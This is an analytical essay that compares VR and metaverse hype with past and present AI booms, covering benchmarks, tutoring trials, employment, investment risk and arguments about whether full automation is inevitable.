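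Virtual reality also works well for practising tasks that are dangerous or expensive to practise for real. In a small randomised trial published in 2002, surgical trainees who had practised on a VR simulator dissected gallbladders 29% faster than those who had not, and made far fewer errors. The simulator used a screen and surgical handles, not a headset. Games are the most popular use of headsets. *Gorilla Tag*, in which players swing their arms to run and climb as gorillas, had earned more than $100 million by mid-2024. These are useful tools and good businesses, but they are specialised, and training surgeons this way does not depend on the wider public adopting virtual worlds.

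Smart glasses have sold much better than headsets recently. EssilorLuxottica, which makes them with Meta, sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025. Hong sees the glasses as a recycled version of Google Glass, which Google stopped selling to consumers in 2015. He cites the backlash against the glasses as a sign that companies were not responding to broad demand. Given the sales, demand is probably larger than Hong allows, although many people dislike being near the cameras.

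Most of the glasses have no display. People buy them to take pictures, listen to music and ask an AI assistant questions. The wearer stays in the real world, so these sales are not a late success for the metaverse.

### Whether a new name cancels the old promise

Wählisch argues that rebranding keeps hype going. Organisations can renew their promises and attract new support without having to account for their earlier claims, while keeping the staff, investments and ambitions built up under the old name. Because "metaverse" was vague, headset makers, game studios and sellers of digital property could all see their own interests in it, and each could later return to a narrower description of its work. Wählisch therefore recommends tracking the same people and commitments as the names change.

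Anyone who does this with the VR industry will find plenty of support for the argument. XRA (2026) now describes XR as a field that includes spatial computing and "AI-enabled wearables", and says XR helps AI work more naturally with people. In February 2024 Zuckerberg told investors about progress on "advancing AI and the metaverse" (Meta, 2024). In the equivalent statement two years later, he looked forward to advancing "personal superintelligence" and did not mention the metaverse.

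The promise about VR has also moved to a later date and a different product. In October 2026 Meta said it would release new VR devices only after major breakthroughs. It has announced no new Quest, and its next device is a $1,299.99 pair of VR glasses due in spring 2027. Zuckerberg still believes that VR is the first step towards everyday glasses with holographic images, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Meta CEO扎克伯格：长期烧钱的Muse和Reality Labs终于盈利在望* (2026). He may be right about the engineering, but their weak sales hardly matter if headsets are judged as a step towards the next great platform rather than as the platform itself.

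A technology can get a new name for reasons other than avoiding blame. Reality Studies compares "metaverse" to "cyberspace", a word that people rarely use now although nobody would say that cyberspace is dead. People stopped saying "cyberspace" while internet use was rising, because being online had become ordinary, but they stopped saying "metaverse" while Horizon Worlds was struggling to keep its users. Since a word can fall out of use in either situation, only figures on the technology's use can show whether it has become ordinary or has failed to catch on.

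Some companies have innocent reasons to choose a new term. Apple had made none of the forecasts about the metaverse, so it had no broken promise to hide when it spoke of spatial computing. Meta's losses have also stayed visible under new names, because American rules require listed companies to report the results of their main divisions, and investors can follow Reality Labs from quarter to quarter. Research firms and governments have no similar duty to publish the results of their old forecasts next to the new ones.

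Renaming can also make people forget useful knowledge. *The governance gap*, a paper in Internet Policy Review, argues that the definitions now guiding metaverse policy cut that policy off from decades of research on how virtual communities govern themselves. Second Life faced many problems that policymakers later treated as new. A bank inside the game collapsed in 2007, owing its customers about $750,000 in real money, and the game's operator, Linden Lab, soon banned unlicensed banks. Buyers of crypto-assets lost much more money in similar failures in 2022.

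Investors have been unusually patient with VR. The critic Paris Marx quotes Dave Karpf's description of it as the "rich white kid of technology", which gets another chance and more money however often it fails. Talking Points Memo attributes this patience to the position of the big technology platforms, which by the mid-2010s were growing more slowly and had a great deal of capital and a "huge, huge hunger for the next thing". On this account, the size of the investment reflects the investors' situation more than VR itself.

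### VR, the metaverse and the four questions

Virtual reality headsets work, and the best are far better than those of the 1990s. The future of the metaverse as Gartner described it is less certain. A single environment would require rival companies to let users carry their avatars and possessions from one world to another, and a company that profits from keeping its users has little reason to agree. TradeLens met similar resistance from shipping lines.

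Many people use three-dimensional worlds on phones and computers, mostly for games, but VR headsets have not become common, and lower prices alone probably would not change that. A headset cuts the wearer off from the room, which is fine for an hour's game but awkward for someone cooking or looking after a child. Headsets also still make some people feel sick when their eyes register movement that their inner ears do not.

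Companies had wide freedom over the form their virtual worlds took. Linden Lab built one for ordinary screens, and Meta built one for headsets and then moved it to phones.

Few people use headsets regularly, so the devices have had little chance to change society. Smart glasses may have larger effects, including on people who don't own them. The glasses can record bystanders, often with only a small light on the frame as a warning. Meta chose to put a camera in its glasses, and lawmakers can still decide where people may use it.

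## Two collapsed AI booms and the boom since 2022

Like virtual reality, AI disappointed its backers long before its current boom. Funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and researchers call the lean years after each collapse "AI winters". OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 began a third and far larger boom, and people who doubt it will last often point to the earlier two.

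### What the first researchers promised

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write one of the first programs to prove theorems in logic, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could. The American and British governments paid for much of the research, and American agencies were especially interested in automatic translation from Russian.

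Many early programs solved problems by searching through possible steps, which worked on small puzzles but took too long on larger ones. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so a program that looks *d* moves ahead has to consider roughly 35ᵈ positions, or about 1.5 million for four moves and more than 2 trillion for eight. A computer a thousand times faster could look only about two moves further.

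In 1966 a committee advising the US government found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much, and federal support for it largely ended. Britain's Science Research Council then asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, to review AI research. In his 1973 report, Lighthill wrote that no part of the field had yet had the major impact its researchers had promised. He put much of the blame on how fast the number of possibilities a program must search grows as problems get larger. Britain soon limited its support to a few universities. The US Defense Department's research agency also cut its spending on AI, under pressure from Congress to fund work with a direct military use.

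Pitkäranta and Hyvönen trace the first AI winter to a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert about neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. Minsky and Papert showed the limits of networks with a single layer of adjustable connections, and many readers concluded that all neural networks were a dead end. A few researchers kept working on networks with many layers, which are now the basis of ChatGPT.

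### Expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation

The boom of the 1980s relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, such as "if the order includes this disk drive, add that cable". Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to check and complete customers' computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Promoters expected similar programs to do much of the work of doctors, geologists and engineers.

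In 1982 Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason with logic, translate languages and converse with people. It cost roughly $400 million. Britain and the United States soon started large computing programmes of their own, partly because they feared falling behind Japan, which turned out to be less of a threat than they had thought.

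Expert systems were expensive to maintain because staff had to revise thousands of rules as products changed. Specialists also often could not put what they knew into rules. In 1987 the market collapsed for Lisp machines, the specialised computers that ran many of these programs, because ordinary workstations had become fast enough and cost less. When the Fifth Generation project ended in 1992, its engineers had built working parallel computers but nothing that could hold a conversation, and few companies wanted the machines.

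Promoters soon turned to software agents that would act for their users online. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen quote a 1996 warning that an information business which did not invest in agents "may be committing commercial hara-kiri". Its author conceded three years later that expectations had been too high. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen suggest that the companies that did invest may have been the ones that harmed themselves, but add that this failure proves nothing about agents built with newer methods. Their caution was wise, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records and tests software by itself.

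The critics of both booms were right about the methods of the time and about the dates. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, almost thirty years after Simon and Newell's deadline. A year earlier, a program had proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra little known outside the field. It was defensible for an official to cut funding in 1973 because the promised results were not coming soon, but wrong to conclude that they would never come.

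### Forecasts in the present boom

By the summer of 2024 many commentators expected another collapse. In August The Economist reported that the shares of Western companies leading in AI had fallen 10% from their July peak, and that only about 5% of American companies used AI to produce goods or services. The next month the chipmaker Nvidia lost $279 billion of its market value, more than any American company had ever lost in a day. The Los Angeles Times column *The air begins to leak out of the overinflated AI bubble* (2024) took the fall as a bad sign for AI as a whole. But the share of American companies using AI had nearly doubled by August 2025, and Nvidia was worth $5 trillion by the end of that October.

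The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* followed in May 2025. It cited a survey in which 42% of companies had abandoned most of their generative AI pilot projects, up from 17% a year earlier. Companies had data in separate, outdated systems, could not hire the right staff, and worried that a chatbot would make a damaging mistake. John Lovelock of Gartner expected the slump to last until the end of 2026. The article did not predict that AI would fail, and it noted that about 800 million people were using ChatGPT each week, twice as many as in February.

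Some promoters, by contrast, overestimated how fast AI would improve. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that there would be an AI smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", as Morris (2024) reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*. A month later he gave the same date for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Late in 2025 he told staff at his company xAI that AGI might arrive in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025). Musk has faced few consequences for the missed prediction.

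People who kept score of their predictions had more mixed results. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey of 413 people's forecasts for 2025. The typical forecast was about right on AI test scores, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care. Those who expected AI to surpass people at every mental task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so one year's results were weak evidence for either view. The investor-written State of AI Report counts 33 of its own 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as correct and another 13 as partly correct.

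Overly cautious AI forecasts became more common in 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author made predictions in mid-January and by early March thought one of them, about how long a software task AI could complete, was clearly too conservative.

### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics provides unusually good evidence about AI because promoters cannot relabel a wrong answer or postpone its deadline. In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI released Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath test. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote its 50 problems, each condensing weeks of research into a question whose answer a computer could check. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported a best score of 6.3%, or three of the 48 problems that Epoch kept private. Other accounts put the best score at about 5%. Epoch suggested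 on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

It took 14 months. By January 2026 AI models had together solved 17 of the 48 problems, according to Epoch AI (2026). In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 out of 41 on a revised set, and solved the only problem that had defeated every earlier model. The reporter henry (2026) writes in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that its solution resembled the one that the problem's author, Jay Pantone, had in mind, whereas earlier models had tended to look for numerical shortcuts. Few forecasters had expected such a score. In May 2026 traders on the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* gave only a 4% chance that any model would reach 90% by the end of the year.

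The old and new scores are not perfectly comparable. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. Before then, a model could have lost marks for a right answer, but that accounts for little of the rise. Even if all three problems solved in July 2025 were among the 31 that Epoch did not change, the score on those 31 would have been only about 10%. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% without that access.

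Stronger evidence came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

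Mathematicians are still working out why the proof works. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a guide in ordinary mathematical language, had reached 265 pages within two days and was far from finished. The proof was also not a lucky one-off. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, that was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

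AI's mathematical ability is still uneven. Epoch tested GPT-6 Astra on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, asking for complete proofs, and the model solved two. But the present boom has delivered capabilities and a level of use that blockchain, NFTs and virtual reality did not. ChatGPT approached a billion weekly users in less than three years, about as many people as Meta had hoped to bring into the metaverse in ten years.

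These results confirm many forecasts about what AI would be able to do. But companies chose to spend enormous sums building these systems, so the results do not show that the systems would have appeared whatever people decided.

### Three trials of AI tutors

A model that can prove theorems may not teach them well. Three randomised trials of AI tutors published in 2026 had very different results.

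Pupils in Sierra Leone used Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks with their teachers in charge. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) found that their maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Stronger pupils gained most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between them and the rest.

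*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils with access to its AI tutor rarely used it, and they made small gains similar to those the website produces without a tutor.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at an American university and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. A drop of that size would move a median student down to about the 36th percentile.

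The trials differed in the students' ages, subjects and measures of success, so they cannot show which difference mattered. Google was also testing its own product. Teachers directed the work in Sierra Leone, which may have helped, and some university students may have let the tutor do work they needed to practise themselves. The results do show that schools should not all expect the same effect from AI tutoring. A head teacher who believes that AI in classrooms is inevitable still has to decide who will use it, for what and under whose supervision.

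### The missing white-collar jobs

The evidence on employment is harder to interpret, because researchers can't run a randomized experiment on AI across the whole economy. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall came from people employers never hired, and the researchers named AI as a possible cause.

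The timing is a reason to doubt that AI caused the whole decline. The decline began five months after ChatGPT's release, and more than a year later only about one American company in twenty was using AI in production. Interest rates had risen from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5% by the middle of 2023, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that the pre-2020 trend would have continued, but some of that growth might have slowed anyway.

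A comparison between occupations gives somewhat stronger support for an effect of AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records to follow workers aged 22 to 25. In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, their employment fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, even after adjusting for shocks to individual firms. This fits the finding that employers are hiring less rather than dismissing people. However, the study was not an experiment, and exposed occupations may have differed in other ways.

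Examples from individual companies support both sides. The Economist reported in May 2025 that Microsoft had laid off 6,000 people, many of them reportedly software engineers, and that the payments company Klarna was rehiring for customer-service jobs after its chief executive admitted cutting too many.

Even in programming, where AI has spread fastest, people disagree about how much it speeds up the work. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives one forecaster's estimate that AI doubles the speed of coding. It also cites a study by the evaluation group METR that found a speed-up of between 4% and 20%, which METR thought was too low, and a survey in which Anthropic's staff put it at about four times on average. Employers would plan for very different workforces depending on which figure they believed. These estimates don't settle whether full automation is unavoidable, because that argument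 is about what competition will eventually force employers to do.

### Who could lose money

A technology can succeed while its investors lose money. *When the AI bubble bursts* (Dunn, 2024) describes how Charles Darwin, one of thousands of people who put their savings into British railways, sold his shares in the London and North Western Railway in 1852 "with groans & sighs". Railway shares had lost about two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, while the network more than doubled in length.

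Spending on AI is large enough to make such losses possible. In May 2025 The Economist reported that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta was on course to reach 28% of their revenue that year, up from 12% a decade earlier. By February 2026 the four companies planned capital spending of about $650 billion for the year, much of it on data centres and chips.

AI revenue is much smaller but growing very quickly. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on AI forecasting, puts the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at an annual rate of $30.5 billion in December 2025, and its writer admits to having been "much too bearish about AI revenue". The newsletter forecast $110 billion for December 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its revenue alone had passed an annual rate of $30 billion.

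A rough calculation shows the difficulty. If the $650 billion buys equipment that lasts five years, it costs

$650 billion ÷ 5 = $130 billion a year

before anyone has paid for electricity or staff. That is more than the three AI companies' combined revenue would be even if the forecast of $110 billion came true, and the equipment bought in other years has to pay for itself too.

The comparison is unfair to the four companies in some ways, because part of the money goes on warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and they also use AI to sell more advertising and improve their own products. But it also understates their risk. The Economist observed that their AI cloud revenue came mostly from AI laboratories and start-ups, some of which they were funding themselves. If investors stopped financing the start-ups, the cloud companies would lose customers at the same time.

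A crash would leave less behind than the railway boom did, because chips go out of date within a few years and track lasts for decades. Progress could slow sharply, since it depends on continued spending on computers. But people would still have the trained models and the knowledge of how to build them. The AI winter that followed Lighthill's report happened because programs could not do what their makers had promised. A financial crash in the late 2020s would not be evidence that AI had failed in the same way.

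### What is left of "deep hype"

Belsunces Gonçalves wrote about AGI as deep hype in 2025, before most of these results. He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promise of AGI. Four are about the technology itself: what AGI means, what it would be for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five are about its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

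His evidence is strongest on the definition of AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to treat AGI as achieved when it had generated at least $100 billion in profits. Because that standard measures profit rather than ability, it could include an unremarkable but popular product and exclude a machine that outperformed every scientist but lost money. The forecasts he collects are also hard to compare, because unless the forecasters mean the same thing, one could be right and another wrong about the same machine. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AGI would begin to happen in 2030.

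Belsunces Gonçalves also says that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition. This is plausible for some promoters, and Musk's changing forecast date fits it well, but the paper does not compare the dates of forecasts and funding rounds. Legg is a counterexample, since he made his forecast in 2011, when AGI attracted little money, and gave the same date again in 2023.

The claim that AGI is "not technically feasible" has aged worse than the rest of the argument. No system can yet do every intellectual task that a person can, as the poor result on the Erdős problems shows. But in 16 months AI went from solving three of Epoch's 48 problems to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who now says that AGI cannot be built has to explain what will stop this progress, and the vagueness of the term does not explain that.

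His political argument still holds, because it does not depend on the technology failing. He complains that promoters present the future of AI as unavoidable, which narrows debate about who should own it and who should benefit. If AGI were impossible, narrowing that debate would mainly waste money and attention, but the debate matters much more if AGI is possible.

### Four answers about AI

Engineers can build systems that do research-level mathematics and a lot of office work. No one knows whether they can build AGI, and people will probably keep disagreeing about what would count as AGI.

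AI is widely used, though companies have found it harder to adopt than individuals have, and user numbers overstate how many people sought it out. The Economist reported in May 2025 that more than 1.5 billion people a month were using the AI summaries in Google's search results. Google showed these summaries in ordinary searches, so people could become users without choosing to.

That decision also shows that the form AI takes is not fixed. Google could have offered the summaries as a separate service, and Klarna could have kept more customer service staff from the start. Researchers moved from rules to neural networks after decades of argument, and much of today's technology comes from an approach that most funders had once given up on.

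AI's effects have varied with how people used it. The tutoring trials are the best evidence, because each compared students with and without access, and the results ranged from a large gain to a large loss. People may find it harder to choose AI's effects on employment, since an employer who doesn't use AI may lose business to one who does.

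## The argument that full automation cannot be avoided

The pressure on employers to keep up with rivals that use AI is part of a broader argument by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. They are sure that someone will build AI agents able to do entire jobs, whatever people decide now. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but cannot stop from reaching the valley floor.

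Their argument has five premises:

1. Inventions appear soon after they become possible, and several people often make the same one independently.
2. Societies that have no contact with each other develop similar technologies, because there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
3. Governments have usually failed when they tried to ban or restrict powerful technologies.
4. People can give up a technology that has a good substitute, but not one that offers a large, quick advantage they cannot get any other way.
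5. AI that replaces workers has such an advantage over AI that only assists them.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that a company's only choices are to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

Several companies are already building AI agents, so the argument depends less on the history of invention than on whether people could agree to hold back, for example through bans, and whether AI that assists workers could compete.

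### Inventions made more than once

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately discovered how to make aluminium by passing a current through its oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design. Brian Potter, in an extract on (Roughly) Daily (2025), adds the light bulb, which Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented in 1880.

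In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries that more than one person had made independently, but they did not count the discoveries that only one person had made, so their list cannot show how common independent discovery is. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to measure how often it happens. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but the answers imply a risk of only about 2.5% for any one project. In structural biology, more than one team worked independently on 2.9% of proteins. Disputes over who had invented something first affected about 0.02% of American patents.

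These rates imply that many ideas have no second discoverer waiting. Suppose a researcher drops a project, and each year there is a 3% chance that someone else publishes the same idea. The chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

or slightly better than even.

A determinist can answer that most papers and patents are minor, while the telephone was worth a fortune and attracted many inventors. If each of ten independent teams had the 3% yearly chance of discovery, the chance that none succeeded in 20 years would fall to about 0.2%. New Things Under the Sun also describes independent discovery as relatively common for ideas that people know will be important. This is enough to support the argument for AI, which many companies are pursuing, but not a general law about technology.

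The claim that inventions appear soon after they become possible is harder to test. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. Potter gives a contrary example in another extract on (Roughly) Daily. The science and technology behind the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. A determinist could reply that Townes needed equipment from wartime radar, and that two Soviet physicists developed the maser independently. But choosing the last missing prerequisite after the event can make almost any delay look short, so a fair test would list the prerequisites beforehand.

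Choices can also make a technology arrive sooner. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago thinks general AI was brought decades closer by choices such as Google's decision to publish the design behind today's language models and donors' decision to fund OpenAI as a non-profit. An estimate of a few years would be easier to defend, because computing power was getting cheaper anyway and other laboratories wanted to use it.

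When an invention has several inventors, people still have to settle who will control it. The telegraph company Western Union owned the rights to Gray's telephone and fought Bell's company over the patent until 1879, at a cost of millions of dollars. If Western Union had won, Americans would still have had telephones, but possibly from a different monopoly.

### Societies that developed separately

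When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, its people had been separated from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated farms, cities with rectangular street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues compare these similarities with the eyes of humans and octopuses, which evolved separately but have similar lenses, irises and retinas.

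They also list the wheel among the technologies developed by separate civilisations. Drago objects that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not build carts, even though the Maya built a nearly straight road more than sixty miles long. Historians often attribute the absence of carts to a lack of animals to pull them. Drago replies that people could have used wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the animals' backs. The lack of oxen and horses still seems to explain much of the absence, since a wheelbarrow saves much less work than an ox cart. But if so, the efficient solution depends on what else a society has, and knowing the problem is not enough to predict the technology.

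Mexico eventually got carts, but the Spanish brought them. Drago rightly distinguishes the spread of an invention from its independent discovery. He also objects that nobody can disprove a prediction with no time limit, because its defenders can always say it needs more time.

The same invention can also have very different effects. Chinese printers had movable type about 400 years before Johannes Gutenberg, but they needed thousands of characters, so carving a whole page into a wooden block was often still more practical. European printers needed only a small set of letters.

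*No True Scotland*, an essay on historical evidence about technology, warns that determinists can end up arguing in a circle if they dismiss ancient societies as not advanced enough to count. If a society counts as a civilisation only when it has roads, armies and stone monuments, then all civilisations will have converged on them by definition. The surviving evidence is also biased towards people who built in stone. The essay cites the wooden towers, 400 to 700 feet tall, that the Kushans built near modern Peshawar in the second century, which eventually burned down after lightning struck them.

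Robert Heilbroner gave a better reason for treating modern societies differently. In a later essay, he argued that capitalism puts economic pressure on inventors, which made the path of technology more predictable in 19th-century America than in ancient Rome. This is plausible, but a determinist who uses it to dismiss the missing carts can't also use the Aztecs as evidence for convergence.

Modern scientists have diverged too. During the First World War, citations to papers from enemy countries fell by 85%, and the titles of papers on the two sides became less alike each year. According to New Things Under the Sun, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years during the Cold War. He had asked everyone in America who might know the answer before he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

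The United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs by 1955 and satellites by early 1958. They converged on the technologies that mattered most to their rivalry, although parts of their mathematics developed separately. This suggests competition explains more of the convergence than any fixed order of discovery does.

### How competition forces adoption

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, calls this explanation military-economic adaptationism. Competition between states and firms selects for powerful technologies and so limits people's choices. In a February 2025 interview with the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, he accepted the old saying that technology only opens a door, but added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

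A new technology usually has many possible uses, and most groups can ignore it at first. Then one group finds a use that makes it richer or stronger. Its rivals have to copy that use, or they gradually lose customers, land or soldiers to the first group. Eventually, most of the remaining groups use the technology, including some that never wanted it.

Competition selects for power, which may not make people better off. Dafoe gives the example of farming, which probably worsened the typical person's health for thousands of years. It also fed larger populations, and farmers displaced many of the hunter-gatherers around them. His mechanism is the best support for the claim that AI will spread, but it gives no reason to expect a good result.

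The mechanism also helps reconcile determinism with social construction. A historian who closely studies one design, such as the bicycle, will see people arguing and choosing. But over centuries and across many societies, choices that leave a group much weaker tend to disappear, while those that hardly affect its strength can last, which is why Japan still has two electrical frequencies.

Competition works faster when the advantage is larger. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size, and one grows by 3% a year while the other grows by 2%. The faster one takes about 71 years to become twice as large as the other. If AI raised the faster country's growth to 10%, it would take about nine years, leaving the slower country much less time to decide whether to follow.

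Competition between states can also weaken. From the 1630s Japan's rulers strictly limited foreign contact, and the country made few improvements to its firearms for two centuries. Isolation gave Japan that choice only while stronger states stayed away, and this ended when American warships arrived in 1853.

Laws can change what competitors are allowed to do. A British mill owner who refused to employ young children in 1830 had higher costs than his rivals. In 1833 Parliament barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, which removed much of that disadvantage. Governments find it harder to bind one another to agreements, since no parliament has authority over them all. Still, only a few companies and countries can build the most advanced AI, and a small group can monitor its members more easily than a large one. People may also get better at making such agreements, and a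 forecast based only on past failures would not account for that.

Dafoe himself is not a fatalist. He told 80,000 Hours that individuals can matter a great deal at decisive moments, and that people trying to influence history should put their effort where it will last. By that standard, a campaign asking one company to accept a permanent disadvantage is a poor choice, but a rule that binds all the competitors may be a good one.

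### Bans, delays and substitutes

Barnett and colleagues give three main examples of failed restrictions. Catholic rulers licensed and censored printers but could not stop Protestantism from growing. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but people smuggled the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which gave officials a way to read encrypted messages, but that policy collapsed within five years.

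The restrictions had more effect than this summary suggests. In Spain and Italy, censorship and the Inquisition kept Protestantism very small, so rulers limited one effect of printing without giving up the press. Encryption programs were also small enough to send over the internet, while training a leading AI model takes large data centres that a government can find. But anyone who obtains a trained model's files can copy them.

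Barnett and colleagues chose cases that support their view, as people who list multiple inventions tend to do, but a critic can choose others, such as silk. For many centuries China kept Europe from learning how to make it, until monks reportedly smuggled silkworm eggs to Constantinople in about 552. A determinist can count this as a failed restriction because the secret got out, but by then generations of Chinese producers had profited from the secret.

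Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate a powerful technology. They discuss human cloning and nuclear power, which many people regard as successful cases of restraint, and reply that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage and that countries without nuclear power can burn coal or gas instead.

Drago says these replies make the theory impossible to disprove, because a technology's advantage counts as decisive if people adopt it and too small if they give it up. The best answer is to have generals, investors or engineers estimate the advantage before anyone tries to restrict the technology. If they agreed that the gain would be quick, large and unavailable by other means, and every major country then gave the technology up for good, that would count heavily against the theory. Barnett and colleagues do not offer such a test.

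People can also create a substitute on purpose. Drago's example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years while it cost more than coal. As companies made more solar panels, they learned to make them more cheaply. Renewables supplied about a third of the world's electricity in 2025 (Drago's "close to half" is too high). Solar power spread because it became cheap, so a determinist can fairly say that economic incentives still decided the outcome, but governments had helped to change those incentives. Drago wants people to do the same for AI by investing early in systems that help workers, which is an example of differential technology development.

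### Replacing workers or assisting them

Barnett and colleagues compare two ways of cleaning rooms to show why companies would replace workers rather than give them better tools. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, so the number of workers limits how many rooms can be cleaned at once. A company with a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once.

The same limit applies to office work. Suppose a report takes 100 minutes to write, and AI does everything instantly except for 10 minutes of checking, which a person still does. The worker can produce at most ten times as many reports as before, however good the AI becomes, unless the check is removed.

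But the check may be worth its cost. Suppose a report costs $10 with a human check and $1 without one, and the check catches every serious error. If *p* is the chance of a serious error and *E* is what the error costs the company, skipping the check saves money only when

1 + *p* × *E* < 10

If an error costs $100, the company should skip the check when fewer than 9% of reports contain one. If an error costs $10,000, it should skip the check only when fewer than 0.09% do. Full automation would therefore reach some jobs much earlier than others. Lawmakers can influence the timing, because liability rules help determine what an error costs a company.

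Drago thinks assistive AI could keep its lead for a long time. It has more potential customers, so its makers can learn faster, and when he wrote in October 2025 it was more useful than agents that worked alone. That last advantage has weakened because agents now finish many tasks without help. He also proposes AI models that know one person's values and experience and work only for that person. Such a model might compete well where local knowledge matters, but if the person has to approve each report, as in the example of the reports, a system that needs no approval will still be faster.

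### If one company withdraws

Even if competition makes automation very likely, a company must still decide whether to take part. Companies often say that if they do not build a technology, others will, and politicians say much the same about rival countries. To test the argument, suppose that five equally capable firms work independently on full automation, and that one firm alone would take ten years on average. If each firm's chance of success stays constant over time, the average wait with *n* firms is 10 ÷ *n* years.

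| Firms at work | Average wait | Added delay if one more leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 years | 6 months |
| 4 | 2 years 6 months | 10 months |
| 3 | 3 years 4 months | 1 year 8 months |
| 2 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1 | 10 years | Nobody is left to build it |

A firm that withdraws would delay automation by about six months if it were one of five, and by about ten days if it were one of twenty. The delay would be even shorter if the other firms hired its staff and took over its funding. Skilled staff are scarce, though. Drago notes that Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher a billion dollars, which would make little sense if many others could do the same work.

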